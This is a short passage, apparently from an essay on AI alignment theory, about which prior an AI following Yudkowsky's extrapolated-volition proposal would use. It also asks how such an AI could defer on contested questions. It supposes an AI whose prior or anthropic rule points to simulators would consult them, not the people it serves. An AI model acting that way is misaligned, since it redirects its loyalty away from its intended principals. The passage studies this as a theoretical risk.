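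It is also unclear whose prior the AI would use. Evidence may never settle the disagreement between people who think shorter programs are more likely to be true and people who don't, or between people who take one box in Newcomb's problem and people who take two. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. If they agree about wetlands but not about how to count copies, the AI could protect the wetlands and put off large decisions that depend on the number of copies. But it can't put off every decision, because it must choose which people to ask before it can find out what they would say about priors, and an AI whose prior or anthropic rule points to the simulators will ask them.
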